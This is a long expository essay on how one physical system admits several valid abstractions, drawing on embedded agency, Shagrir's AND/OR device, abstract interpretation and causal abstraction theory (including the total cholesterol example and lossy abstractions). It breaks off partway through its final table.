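# Several valid abstractions of one system, and which computation an agent should take itself to be running

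## The question and a three-level device that shows it

An abstraction of a physical system is a description that leaves out detail but can still be used to answer some class of questions correctly. A street map is an abstraction of a city, and a pressure reading is an abstraction of a very large number of moving molecules. Most systems have several correct abstractions. For a circuit, a computer or a brain, these can be different computations. One engineer might describe a chip as adding numbers while another describes it as doing something else, and the same voltages can support both descriptions.

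This is harmless for most purposes, but it becomes a problem for an agent that is itself such a system. The agent has to plan with a model of a world that includes itself, and work out which events in that model are its own decisions. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the study of what it means for agents made of physical parts to reason and choose. Work on it draws on causal modelling, program analysis, the philosophy of computation and decision theory.

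### Agents inside the world they model

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, and it is smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She has no screen or controller, her brain is made of the same stuff as everything around it, and whichever action she takes is itself a fact about the world she is trying to predict.

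Most formal theories of rational choice describe Alexei. The usual example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which assigns probabilities to a very broad class of computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it is not among the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true world lies outside the first one's hypotheses, and any guarantee that assumes the true world is among them no longer applies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to prove familiar criticisms of AIXI, using a variant that treats its actions and observations as one joint history.

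Emmy's first problem is that she is too small to hold a model of the world in every detail. Such a model would have to include an equally detailed model of Emmy, and that self-model, the part of her world model that stands for her, would be as big as she is. Making her bigger does not help, because the self-model would grow too. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study an agent that is an automaton occupying a finite patch of its environment. The environments are like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a fixed rule computes each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, so for any finite agent there are sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot realise. The theorem is about behaviour rather than self-models,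 so it supports Demski and Garrabrant's argument but does not prove it.

A small agent might not have to discard detail to describe its world, because a world with enough regularity could have a short exact description. Demski and Garrabrant allow that such an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions. It still could not work out most of what follows from them, so for questions such as whether a bridge will hold, it would have to use a coarser model that contains bridges.

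So an embedded agent ends up with several models, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call multi-level world models. They compare the agent's situation to having several Bayes nets (diagrams of variables and the probabilistic dependences between them) that describe the same world at different levels of accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent must use the less accurate nets most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. It also has to translate between the levels, because they do not match perfectly. When two levels contradict each other, the cause may just be that one is an approximation, or it may be that one of the models is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory does not explain any of this very well.

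The agent also has to find itself in the model. AIXI treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent, but Emmy's environment has no such slot. She knows something about her own thoughts by introspection and something about the physical world by observation. To connect the two, she needs what Demski and Garrabrant, following Rob Bensinger, call a bridging hypothesis, which identifies a particular pattern in the physical world as the thing that has her thoughts. They are not sure that this is the right structure, and it is certainly not how people imagine babies learning, but some such connection is necessary before Emmy can ask what would happen if she acted differently.

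### Two questions about maps

We can think of any model smaller than the world as a map. Some questions arise even with a single map. Which queries can we answer reliably with it? How do we translate a question about the territory into a question about the map, and translate the answer back? Which territories can have a map much smaller than themselves, and how much can we leave out of the map and still answer a given class of queries? Which different territories would fit the same map?

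A further question is how to use several maps together consistently when they support different queries. Suppose a construction crew needs to dig a trench. The street map shows which roads the trench would block and how the lorries will get in, and the water-main map shows where the pipes run. The crew wants a spot clear of both traffic and pipes, so it has to combine the maps. This differs from the problem of levels because each map includes details that the other omits, so neither is a rougher version of the other.

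If the street map and the water company's map are both to scale, one can be laid over the other. But suppose the water company draws its network the way many metro operators draw theirs, with the connections right and the distances wrong. An engineer can use this diagram to find which valve to close, but a foreman who lays it over the street map to decide where to dig may burst a main. Each map is correct for the queries its makers had in mind, but neither was made to show where the pipes lie under the streets.

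The other question is how an agent recognises its own computation in the territory. Any agent that plans has to consider what would happen if it took different actions, including ones it won't take. Its map therefore has to represent causes and effects, and a supposed change on the map has to correspond to some change in the world. An embedded agent must also know which of the changes it can suppose on the map are changes to its own output and which are changes to something else it is modelling.

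### One device, two logic gates

Both questions arise even for hardware far simpler than any agent. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes an electrical device with two input channels and one output channel. Each channel carries a voltage that is High (7 to 10 volts), Medium (4 to 6 volts) or Low (0 to 3 volts). The device outputs High if both inputs are High, Low if both are Low, and Medium for the other seven of the nine possible input pairs. The last two columns of the table show two ways to translate each row into 0s and 1s.

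| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only High counts as 1 | Medium and High count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium | High | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium | Low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
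| Low | Medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only High counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If Medium also counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. The two columns differ in the seven of nine rows where the output is Medium, but they do not contradict each other, because 0 in the AND column means "not High", 1 in the OR column means "not Low", and a Medium voltage is both.

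The *mechanism* is the physical system at the finest level of description under discussion, here the device with its three voltage ranges. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) call the list of physical inputs and outputs at such a level a *grounding function*. They point out that one system can have several grounding functions, at macroscopic, microscopic or quantum grain, and that each proposed grounding function is a scientific hypothesis about the system, which measurement can refute.

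A *labelling* is a map from the physical states of the mechanism to the states of a computation, such as "High counts as 1, everything else as 0". (Fresco and colleagues use the word for the relabelled list that such a map produces, which is nearly equivalent.) For a device this simple, a *computation* is a table over the labels alone, such as AND or OR. The mechanism implements a computation under a labelling when every physical row, once translated into labels, agrees with the computation's table.

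Some labellings fail this test. There are six ways to label the three levels with 0 and 1 using both symbols. Two are the columns above, and two more swap the symbols in those columns, which again gives an OR gate and an AND gate. The remaining two put Medium on its own, and both fail. If Medium is 1 and Low and High are 0, then High with High reads as 0, 0 → 0, but High with Low reads as 0, 0 → 1. The same labelled inputs lead to different labelled outputs, so no truth table describes the device under this labelling.

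An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside to see what follows. For example, a technician might disconnect input 1 from its normal source and hold it at 8 volts. Interventions can also be described in labels, in which case one instruction may cover several physical acts. In the AND description, the technician can carry out "set input 1 to 0" by setting the input to either Low or Medium. The choice doesn't affect the AND description's prediction, because the output is never High when input 1 is at either level.

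A system with several gates can also compute different things under different labellings. Shagrir pairs the device with a second three-level device, which computes exclusive-or (1 if exactly one input is 1) when only High counts as 1, and OR when Medium and High both do. The pair adds two binary digits under the first labelling and acts as two separate OR gates under the second. He argues that one could build a machine with any number of gates from such parts so that it also implements a different machine of the same size, but he does not claim that ordinary physical systems are like this.

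### Valid descriptions, joint use, and the agent's own case

It is easy to run together three questions about the device that have different answers.

One question is which descriptions are valid. An abstraction is valid for a particular class of questions when its answers match those of the detailed model. Both the AND and the OR description correctly predict their own output label from their own input labels. But the AND description can't be used to tell whether the output has dropped from Medium to Low, because it labels both as 0. Anyone can check validity by hand for the device's nine-row table, but a program or a brain requires formal tests, which must also cover interventions.

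Two valid descriptions cannot always be combined. Suppose input 2 is Low, and a technician working from the AND description sets input 1 to 0. A colleague working from the OR description then reads the output, which is 0 if the technician used Low and 1 if the technician used Medium. Neither has made a mistake, but their combined question, "what will the OR output be if the AND input is 0?", has no single answer, for much the same reason that the foreman's question about the digger had none.

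Another question is which description an agent should take as itself. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy, a robot, should act as though her decision controls both robots when she learns that a second one has the same source code and has had the same experiences. The answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. Their example assumes that "the same source code" has a definite meaning.

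Suppose Shagrir's device is the last stage of a robot's decision circuit, and two other machines end in ordinary gates, one in an AND gate and the other in an OR gate. If the robot takes itself to be computing AND, it has a reason to think of the AND machine as deciding along with it, and if it takes itself to be computing OR, it has the same reason to think of the OR machine that way. Both descriptions are valid, so checking validity will not help the robot choose between them, and philosophers dispute whether any further physical fact could.

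Even if the robot knew for certain which function it was computing, it could still be unsure whether its output was 0 or 1. Shagrir describes another three-level device that outputs High if both inputs are High, Low if at least one is Low, and Medium otherwise. It is an AND gate on both labellings, but when both inputs are Medium, the same physical event is 0, 0 → 0 on one labelling and 1, 1 → 1 on the other.

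## When an abstraction is valid and what can be inferred through it

Shagrir's device can be checked row by row, but a large program, a gas or a bloodstream has too many states to list. The four tests of validity below are ordered from weakest to strictest. The weakest requires the abstraction to yield correct answers to some chosen questions, and the strictest also requires it to yield correct predictions of what would happen if someone interfered with the system.

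### Matching answers

Write $M$ for the detailed model, $A$ for the abstract one, and $\tau$ for the map that turns detailed states into abstract states. (A labelling is a map of this sort.) Let $Q$ be a class of questions that we can put to either model. The abstraction is valid for $Q$ if

$$A(q) = M(q) \quad \text{for every question } q \text{ in } Q,$$

where $M(q)$ is the detailed model's answer after translation into the abstract vocabulary.

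Suppose a counter shows one digit, which goes up by one every second and returns to 0 after 9. One description records only whether the digit is even or odd, and another records only whether it is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Both are valid for questions about the present. But if $Q$ also contains "what will the reading be in one second?", the even/odd description remains valid and the low/high one does not, because 3 and 4 are both low, but a second later 3 has become 4, which is low, and 4 has become 5, which is high.

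So validity depends on the class of questions $Q$ as much as on the abstraction. John Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* uses stars as an example. Astronomers can treat stars as points with mass, position and momentum and correctly predict how they move when they are far apart, but not when two come close enough for tides to tear them apart. One could make almost any abstraction valid by shrinking $Q$ to a single question, but then, as Wentworth says, one might as well compute that answer directly. He wants $Q$ to contain most or all of the questions that we can state in the abstract vocabulary.

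### Vague answers and exact ones

The low/high description can't predict the next reading exactly, but it can still avoid being wrong. From either "low" or "high", it could predict "low or high", which is true but unhelpful.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot built a theory of program analysis, abstract interpretation, around answers of this kind in 1977. Each abstract value $a$ stands for a set of detailed states, written $\gamma(a)$. If $f$ is one step of the program and $g$ is the corresponding abstract step, then $g$ is *sound* when

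$$s \in \gamma(a) \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) \in \gamma(g(a)).$$

If the abstract value covers the true state before the step, the new abstract value covers the true state after it, though it may also cover other states.

A common example is an abstraction that keeps the signs of numbers and discards their sizes. A positive number times a negative number is always negative, so abstract multiplication can return the exact sign. A positive number plus a negative number could have any sign, so abstract addition has to return "any sign". If a program divides by $x$ and the analysis gives "positive" for $x$, then no run divides by zero at that point, and the programmer can rely on this without testing. If the analysis gives "any sign", the program may divide by zero, or $x$ may be 7 in every run. Soundness therefore lets us trust what the abstraction rules out, but not assume that everything it leaves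 open can happen.

A chain of sound steps is sound, though it tends to get vaguer along the way. If an analyser knows only that $x$ lies between 0 and 10, and it subtracts $x$ from $x$ using the ranges alone, it gets a range from −10 to 10, although the true answer is always 0. An analyser that returned "anything" at every step would also be sound, so soundness doesn't make an abstraction informative. (Running several abstractions side by side can win back some of the precision.)

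A more demanding test removes the vagueness. We require a single abstract next state, and it has to be the right one:

$$\tau(f(s)) = g(\tau(s)) \quad \text{for every detailed state } s.$$

On the left side of the equation, we let the system take its step and then abstract, while on the right we abstract first and then take the abstract step. Mathematicians draw these two routes as a square and say that the diagram *commutes* when both give the same result. The even/odd description commutes. From 7, the counter moves to 8, which is even, and the abstract step also turns "odd" into "even". The equation holds at every later step too, so someone who knows only that the counter is odd now can work out whether it will be even in an hour. No function $g$ satisfies the equation for the low/high description.

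Many systems don't have a definite next state, only probabilities. The same test then applies to the probabilities. Take a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends by chance on its present state and on nothing earlier, and suppose that tomorrow's weather follows from today's like this:

| Today | Sunny tomorrow | Cloudy tomorrow | Rainy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
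| Cloudy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rainy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A forecaster merges cloudy and rainy into "dull". From a cloudy day the chance of a dull tomorrow is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and from a rainy day it is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The figures agree, so "dull" has a definite chance of leading to "dull", and the merged weather is a Markov chain too. The general condition, *strong lumpability*, is that for any two groups $B$ and $C$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$ in $B$,

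$$\sum_{t \in C} P(s, t) = \sum_{t \in C} P(s', t),$$

where $P(s,t)$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $t$.

If the forecaster instead merges sunny and cloudy into "dry", the condition fails, because rain follows a sunny day with chance 0.2 and a cloudy day with chance 0.5. The chance of rain after a dry day then depends on how likely that day was to be sunny or cloudy, and the previous day's weather affects this. A dry day that follows a rainy one is more likely than usual to be cloudy, so the chance of rain the next day is about 0.37, compared with about 0.31 after dry days in general.

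### From the details of one part to those of another

Commuting is a condition on one system as it changes. Wentworth's own condition applies to a system with separate parts, and it tells us when knowledge about one part can reach another through the abstraction. The summary of each part should carry all the information about that part that is relevant far away, so that the details of separate parts are independent once we know the summaries. For two parts with details $L_1$ and $L_2$ and summaries $H_1$ and $H_2$, we can write this as

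$$P(L_1, L_2 \mid H_1, H_2) = P(L_1 \mid H_1)\, P(L_2 \mid H_2).$$

The churning of plasma inside one star has approximately this relation to the churning inside another, given the mass, position and momentum of each.

Suppose an astronomer has detailed data on star 1 and wants to know what they imply about the details of star 2. Wentworth describes a route in three steps. She uses her data to work out the summary of star 1, then uses the abstract model to predict the summary of star 2 from it, and finally updates her beliefs about the details of star 2 in the light of its summary. If the condition holds, this gives the same result as going directly from one set of details to the other:

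$$P(L_2 \mid L_1) = \sum_{h} P(L_2 \mid H_2 = h)\, P(H_2 = h \mid H_1).$$

This is again a commuting diagram. When the diagram commutes, an astronomer predicting solar flares can account for the other stars without looking at their flares. If her predictions depended on those flares, the abstraction would be invalid.

A commenter objected that two distant stars could be identical in every detail without invalidating a calculation of the sun's path. Wentworth agrees, since two dice can land on the same number and still be independent. The abstraction fails only if the details are systematically related, given whatever we know about them. Two organisms of one species are related in this way because the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other. Two running copies of one program are too, and Wentworth applies the condition to a decision problem that involves such copies.

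### Agreement about interventions

All of this concerns systems that nobody interferes with. An abstraction can predict such a system very well and still be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted on the system.

The standard tool here is a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of other variables and outside noise, and usually a list of allowed interventions. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. The only allowed interventions are removing one or both bulbs, because nobody in the example can reach the switch or cover the window.

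They then define when one such model is an *exact transformation* of another. We need the map $\tau$ from detailed states to abstract states and a second map, $\omega$, from detailed interventions to abstract ones. For every allowed detailed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

$P_L^{\,do(i)}$ is the distribution of outcomes in the detailed (low-level) model after the intervention, and $P_H$ is its counterpart in the abstract (high-level) model. For example, one can intervene on the molecules of a gas by heating it and then calculate the new temperature and pressure, or translate "heat the gas" into terms of temperature and pressure and do the calculation in the abstract model. The abstraction is valid only if the two results agree.

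Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on $\omega$. First, every abstract intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the abstract model contains only interventions that someone could carry out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order. If one detailed intervention includes another, as removing both bulbs includes removing the first, then its translation must include the other's translation. They also prove that an exact abstraction of an exact abstraction is an exact abstraction of the original model.

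Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider this definition too permissive. They show that exact transformations can relate models that most people would regard as significantly different. This can happen because the definition compares probability distributions and lets us choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, so a convenient choice of either the distribution or $\omega$ can hide a difference. They propose a series of stricter definitions.

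An election illustrates the original definition. Ninety-nine voters vote for or against a proposal, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The abstract model replaces the voters with three groups of 33, records how many in each group vote in favour, and replaces the overall total with who won. This is an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. If someone could also bribe voter 3, it wouldn't be clear which intervention on the group totals matched the bribe.

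The first stricter definition, *uniform transformation*, uses deterministic models, so that no choice of distribution can hide differences between them. In the next, *τ-abstraction*, $\tau$ determines $\omega$, so we no longer choose it. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule in terms of the set we get by applying $\tau$ to every detailed state compatible with an intervention. If this is exactly the set of abstract states in which certain abstract variables have certain values, the intervention translates into setting those variables to those values. For example, fixing every vote in group 1 translates into fixing that group's total. Bribing voter 3 has no translation, because the group's total can still be anything from 1 to 33, which neither fixes the total nor allows every possible value.

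A *strong* τ-abstraction must cover every intervention that can be stated in the abstract model. A *constructive* one must also group the detailed variables in a particular way. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) sorts them into separate clusters, one for each abstract variable, with an optional extra cluster for variables that the abstraction ignores. Each abstract variable's value depends only on its own cluster. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and they conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive because their abstract variables don't correspond to separate clusters. These examples count against the conjecture only if they also meet its conditions. A proof about neural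 networks shows that causal abstraction becomes trivial without some restriction on the map.

Both descriptions of Shagrir's device pass the constructive test. Each channel is its own cluster. Whichever voltage a technician uses to set an input to 0 or 1, the output's label matches the AND table under the AND labelling and the OR table under the OR labelling. Fixing the output's voltage does not affect the inputs in either description. So even this strict form of causal abstraction allows both AND and OR, though it rules out labellings like the ones that put Medium on its own.

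Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, argue that nearly all of these definitions are one equation applied to different questions. They write in the language of category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they compose. If $Q_L$ is a process in the detailed model and $Q_H$ the matching process in the abstract model, then

$$Q_H \circ \tau_X = \tau_Y \circ Q_L,$$

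where $\circ$ means "after", $\tau_X$ abstracts the inputs and $\tau_Y$ abstracts the outputs. If the process is one tick of a counter, this is the commuting square from before. If it is "set these variables and observe the rest", it is constructive causal abstraction.

Lorenz and Tull also distinguish two ways of matching questions across levels. In a *downward* abstraction, each abstract question has a detailed counterpart. For example, "set this group's total" corresponds to "set the votes of everyone in this group". An *upward* abstraction starts with particular detailed interventions and translates each into an abstract one. Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations upward, and most later authors followed them, but Lorenz and Tull think many common definitions are more fundamentally downward.

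Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter condition than any of Beckers and Halpern's. In a *mechanism-level* abstraction, each abstract equation must match its own arrangement of detailed equations. An abstract model that fails this condition can still give the right answer to every question about interventions, even though its individual equations don't correspond to identifiable pieces of the detailed model. Lorenz and Tull prove which ways of clustering the variables allow mechanism-level abstraction, but they leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet the condition.

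### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is a well-known example of a failed causal abstraction. Blood carries cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and researchers once thought the sum of the two was an important variable in the risk of heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues take the example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who used it to show how a causal model can go wrong. Experimenters assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower total cholesterol. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets could raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease.

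Suppose each unit of LDL raises a patient's risk score by 1 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A doctor gives the instruction "raise total cholesterol by 10". If all of the increase is LDL, the score goes up by 10. If all of it is HDL, the score goes down by 10, and if each rises by 5, nothing happens. A diet could also raise LDL by 30 and lower HDL by 20, which follows the instruction and raises the score by 50. In general, if LDL rises by $\ell$, HDL must rise by $10 - \ell$, and the score changes by

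$$\ell - (10 - \ell) = 2\ell - 10,$$

which can be any number at all. The instruction has no single effect.

The AND description of Shagrir's device also leaves the choice of voltage open, but that choice doesn't affect the AND output. In the cholesterol case, the outcome depends on the detail that the instruction leaves open.

Total cholesterol may still be useful for prediction. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, work through an artificial version in which LDL and HDL vary independently by the same amount, and heart disease, as a continuous score, is on average twice LDL minus HDL. Among untreated people, one more unit of total cholesterol goes with half a unit more heart disease on average, so a doctor could use the total to estimate who is ill. If the same relationship is treated as a causal model, in which total cholesterol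 causes heart disease, it predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise heart disease by ½. But a diet that raises LDL by 1 without changing HDL raises heart disease by 2, and one that raises HDL by 1 without changing LDL lowers it by 1. The prediction of ½ is the average of these two effects, so it is right for a diet that raises both equally and wrong for most others.

Jørgensen and colleagues also try reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, but this model fails too. An action that raises LDL by ½ raises heart disease by 1 and total cholesterol by ½, but the model predicts that total cholesterol will rise by only ⅙. They conclude that there may be no adequate causal graph for these two variables.

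An experimenter who had never heard of LDL or HDL could discover that the first model is wrong, because data on total cholesterol and heart disease are enough to show the mismatch. Someone who had measured LDL would be able to detect a problem even earlier, using Wentworth's condition. Among untreated people with the same total, those with more LDL have more heart disease, so the total leaves out some information about the blood that is relevant to the heart.

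### Working with an abstraction that loses too much

The obvious response is to stop adding LDL to HDL. But people often need to compress data without knowing which details matter, and Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, ask what one can still infer in that position. They call the broken requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. Put $F(v, u)$ for the result of applying the detailed model's equations to the values $v$ with noise $u$. The condition is then roughly that

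$$\tau(v) = \tau(v') \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(F(v,u)) = \tau(F(v',u)) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

If an abstraction maps two detailed states to the same abstract state, it must also map their consequences to the same abstract state. This is the same commuting condition, applied to the equations of a causal model. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume it, can rarely check it because the true equations are unknown, and often break it when they reduce the dimensions of their data.

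In one example, two equally common insurance companies sell three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A data scientist records each plan only as "cheap" or "expensive". If somebody is given a cheap plan, their claim succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan it is.

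Xia and Bareinboim propose reading the abstract intervention as a distribution over detailed ones. Giving somebody "a cheap plan" then means giving them plan 1 or plan 2 with certain probabilities. Formally, they split the variable into a part that the abstraction keeps (the price) and a part that it drops (which plan at that price), and treat the dropped part as noise in whatever comes after. In the example, half of each company's sales are cheap plans. Four in five of the first company's cheap plans are plan 1, and four in five of the second company's are plan 2. Using those proportions, the chance of a successful claim under a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company, 0.26 at the second, and 0.5 overall.

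This makes the question answerable, and Xia and Bareinboim show when one can estimate such answers from limited data, with experiments on images. But the answer now depends on the mixture of cheap plans as well as on the plans themselves. If the second company stopped selling plan 2, the figure of 0.26 would be wrong although no plan had changed. An agent that relies on a lossy abstraction like this has to know in detail how its actions will be carried out, or at least that the mixture will stay the same. Similarly, the doctor's "raise total cholesterol by 10" has a definite average effect once we know which diets the patients will follow.

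### Measuring how far an abstraction is from valid

Hardly any abstraction of a natural system is exactly right, so it helps to have a measure of error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended τ-abstraction to abstract models that only approximate the detailed one, and *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, credits the extension with making room for uncertainty as well. Several measures now exist. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give a general form for them. For an abstract intervention $\nu$ and one detailed way $\mu$ of carrying it out, the error is

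$$E(\nu, \mu) = D\big(H(do(\nu)),\; \tau(L(do(\mu)))\big),$$

where $H$ and $L$ give the outcomes in the abstract and the detailed model and $D$ is some measure of the distance between them. It is the gap between the two routes round the square.

Researchers then have to combine the errors for all the pairs of interventions. Some take the worst case and others an average, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that 99 in every 100 cheap insurance plans succeed with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.1. The abstraction predicts that "a cheap plan" succeeds with probability 0.892. Its average error is only about 0.016, but its worst error is 0.792. The average is an adequate measure for an agent that picks plans at random, but not for one that may end up choosing the bad plan every time.

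Méloux and colleagues tested which measures can tell a good abstraction from a bad one. They simulated ten systems, some discrete and some continuous, some static and some changing over time. For each, they took a high-level explanation generally accepted as correct and deliberately broke it by altering either the explanation or the system. They then ran more than thirty measures on the intact and broken versions. Measures that compare only the two models' outputs, how those outputs respond to inputs, or what information the models' internal states contain were all unreliable. Only measures based on interventions reliably told the versions apart, and only when they also tested the variables that the abstraction leaves out.

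That last condition concerns the extra cluster in a constructive abstraction, where the modeller puts whatever she regards as irrelevant. The usual definitions let her do so, but she can test whether those variables are in fact irrelevant by changing them and seeing whether anything happens. Méloux and colleagues built this check into their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, which passed all their tests on all ten systems and could settle on a value with as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, they designed both the measure and the benchmark, and simulated systems with an agreed explanation are the easy case. Still, the failure of the purely observational measures is consistent with the cholesterol example, where a model that fits untreated people perfectly gets the effects of the diets wrong.

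### Which actions count as interventions

Every version of causal abstraction compares interventions in one model with interventions in another. To apply this to a real action, such as a patient following a diet, someone must decide which intervention in the model the action corresponds to. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this decision is much harder than it looks.

The paper opens with a dialogue between Sofia and Omar. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that if Omar sets $B$ to 5, $A$ will keep varying as before. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, and finds that $A$ is stuck at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. He keeps trying until $A$ behaves as she predicted, and she takes this as confirmation. No result could have counted against her model, because she accepts an action as an intervention on $B$ only when its outcome fits that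 model.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that anyone who follows four sensible rules about which actions count as interventions ends up with Sofia's practice, in which an action that changes anything counts as an intervention only if the model predicts its effects correctly. No causal model that fits the undisturbed data can then be refuted. The first rule is that an action with exactly the effects of an intervention in the model counts as that intervention. The second is that no action counts as two interventions with different effects. The third is that whether an action counts as some intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller lists. The fourth is that an action does not count as an intervention if it creates new dependences between variables of a kind the model's graph excludes.

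Solving this problem requires giving something up. One option is to count any action that fixes a variable as setting that variable, whatever else the action does, and to treat a failed prediction as the model's error. Another is to count only the simplest such action, which requires a measure of simplicity from outside the model. In one example, a figure chooses among three places on the left, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1. A model that keeps only "left" and "right" predicts a reward of +1 with probability ⅔ for going left. That prediction is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick a place at random, but wrong if it is to go to the nearest place, where the reward is −1.

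Jørgensen and colleagues call a model *interventionally valid* if it correctly predicts the effect of every action that counts as one of its interventions, and they show that a τ-abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. Suppose a variable $X$ takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and the available actions set it to any one of them. The abstract model writes these values as two binary digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and treats the digits as separate fair coins. Each action on $X$ translates into setting both digits, and the model predicts the effects of setting both correctly. But it also predicts that if we set the second digit to 0, the first will still be a fair coin. Setting $X$ to 1 makes the second digit 0 but also fixes the first, so the prediction fails if this action counts as setting the second digit. Plain τ-abstraction allows this example, whereas strong abstraction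 would exclude it because no action on $X$ corresponds to setting one digit alone.

A coarser model can also predict the effects of actions correctly when the detailed model does not. Suppose $X_3$ is the sum of $X_1$, $X_2$ and some noise, and the available actions set $X_1$, $X_2$, or both. If any action that fixes $X_1$ counts as setting $X_1$, then setting both variables counts too, and the detailed model wrongly predicts that $X_2$ will keep varying. A coarser model that keeps only the sum $X_1 + X_2$ and its effect on $X_3$ avoids this mistake. Adding the two variables is harmless here because, unlike LDL and HDL, they have the same effect. Yet the coarser model is not a τ-abstraction. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates setting $X_1$ alone into doing nothing, since $X_2$ could still bring the sum to any value. But setting $X_1$ can change the sum, whereas doing nothing should not.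 Jørgensen and colleagues take such cases as a reason to prefer some abstractions to the detailed models behind them, and to judge an abstraction first by its predictions about actions and only then by its fit with another model.

They also see a regress in the usual definitions. We can use the map $\omega$ to work out which abstract intervention we have performed, provided we know which detailed intervention we have performed. To know that, we would seem to need a still more detailed model, which has the same problem. In most applications, they see no level at which the problem disappears. Artificial neural networks are an exception, because engineers build them as causal models from the start, and what it means to set a neuron's activation seems unambiguous.

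## When two valid abstractions can be used together

Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* raises the question of how the construction crew can use its two maps together. In a deterministic system, we can always combine two exact descriptions into a more detailed one that is also exact. This is harder when the system involves chance, and under one interpretation of quantum mechanics some combinations are not allowed at all.

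### Keeping both labels

A 24-hour clock moves forward one hour at a time. One description keeps only the remainder when the hour is divided by 4, and another keeps only the remainder when it is divided by 6. Both commute with the ticking of the clock, because each tick adds 1 to the remainder, and a remainder that reaches 4 or 6 goes back to 0. Together, the two remainders determine what a twelve-hour dial would show. If they are 3 and 1, for example, the hour must be 7 or 19. Adding 12 hours changes neither remainder, so even the pair can't distinguish morning from evening.

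The pair of remainders is the *common refinement* of the two descriptions, the description that keeps every distinction made by either. It commutes too, and so does the common refinement of any two descriptions that commute with deterministic dynamics. To prove this, let $f$ be one step of the system, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be two abstraction maps with abstract steps $g_1$ and $g_2$. Define the refinement by $\tau(s) = (\tau_1(s), \tau_2(s))$ and its abstract step by $g(a, b) = (g_1(a), g_2(b))$. Then

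$$\tau(f(s)) = \big(\tau_1(f(s)),\, \tau_2(f(s))\big) = \big(g_1(\tau_1(s)),\, g_2(\tau_2(s))\big) = g(\tau(s)).$$

So we can build the joint description by running the two abstract models side by side and writing down both results, without going back to the detailed model.

For Shagrir's three-level device, the joint description recovers everything:

| Voltage | AND label | OR label |
|---|---|---|
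| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 |
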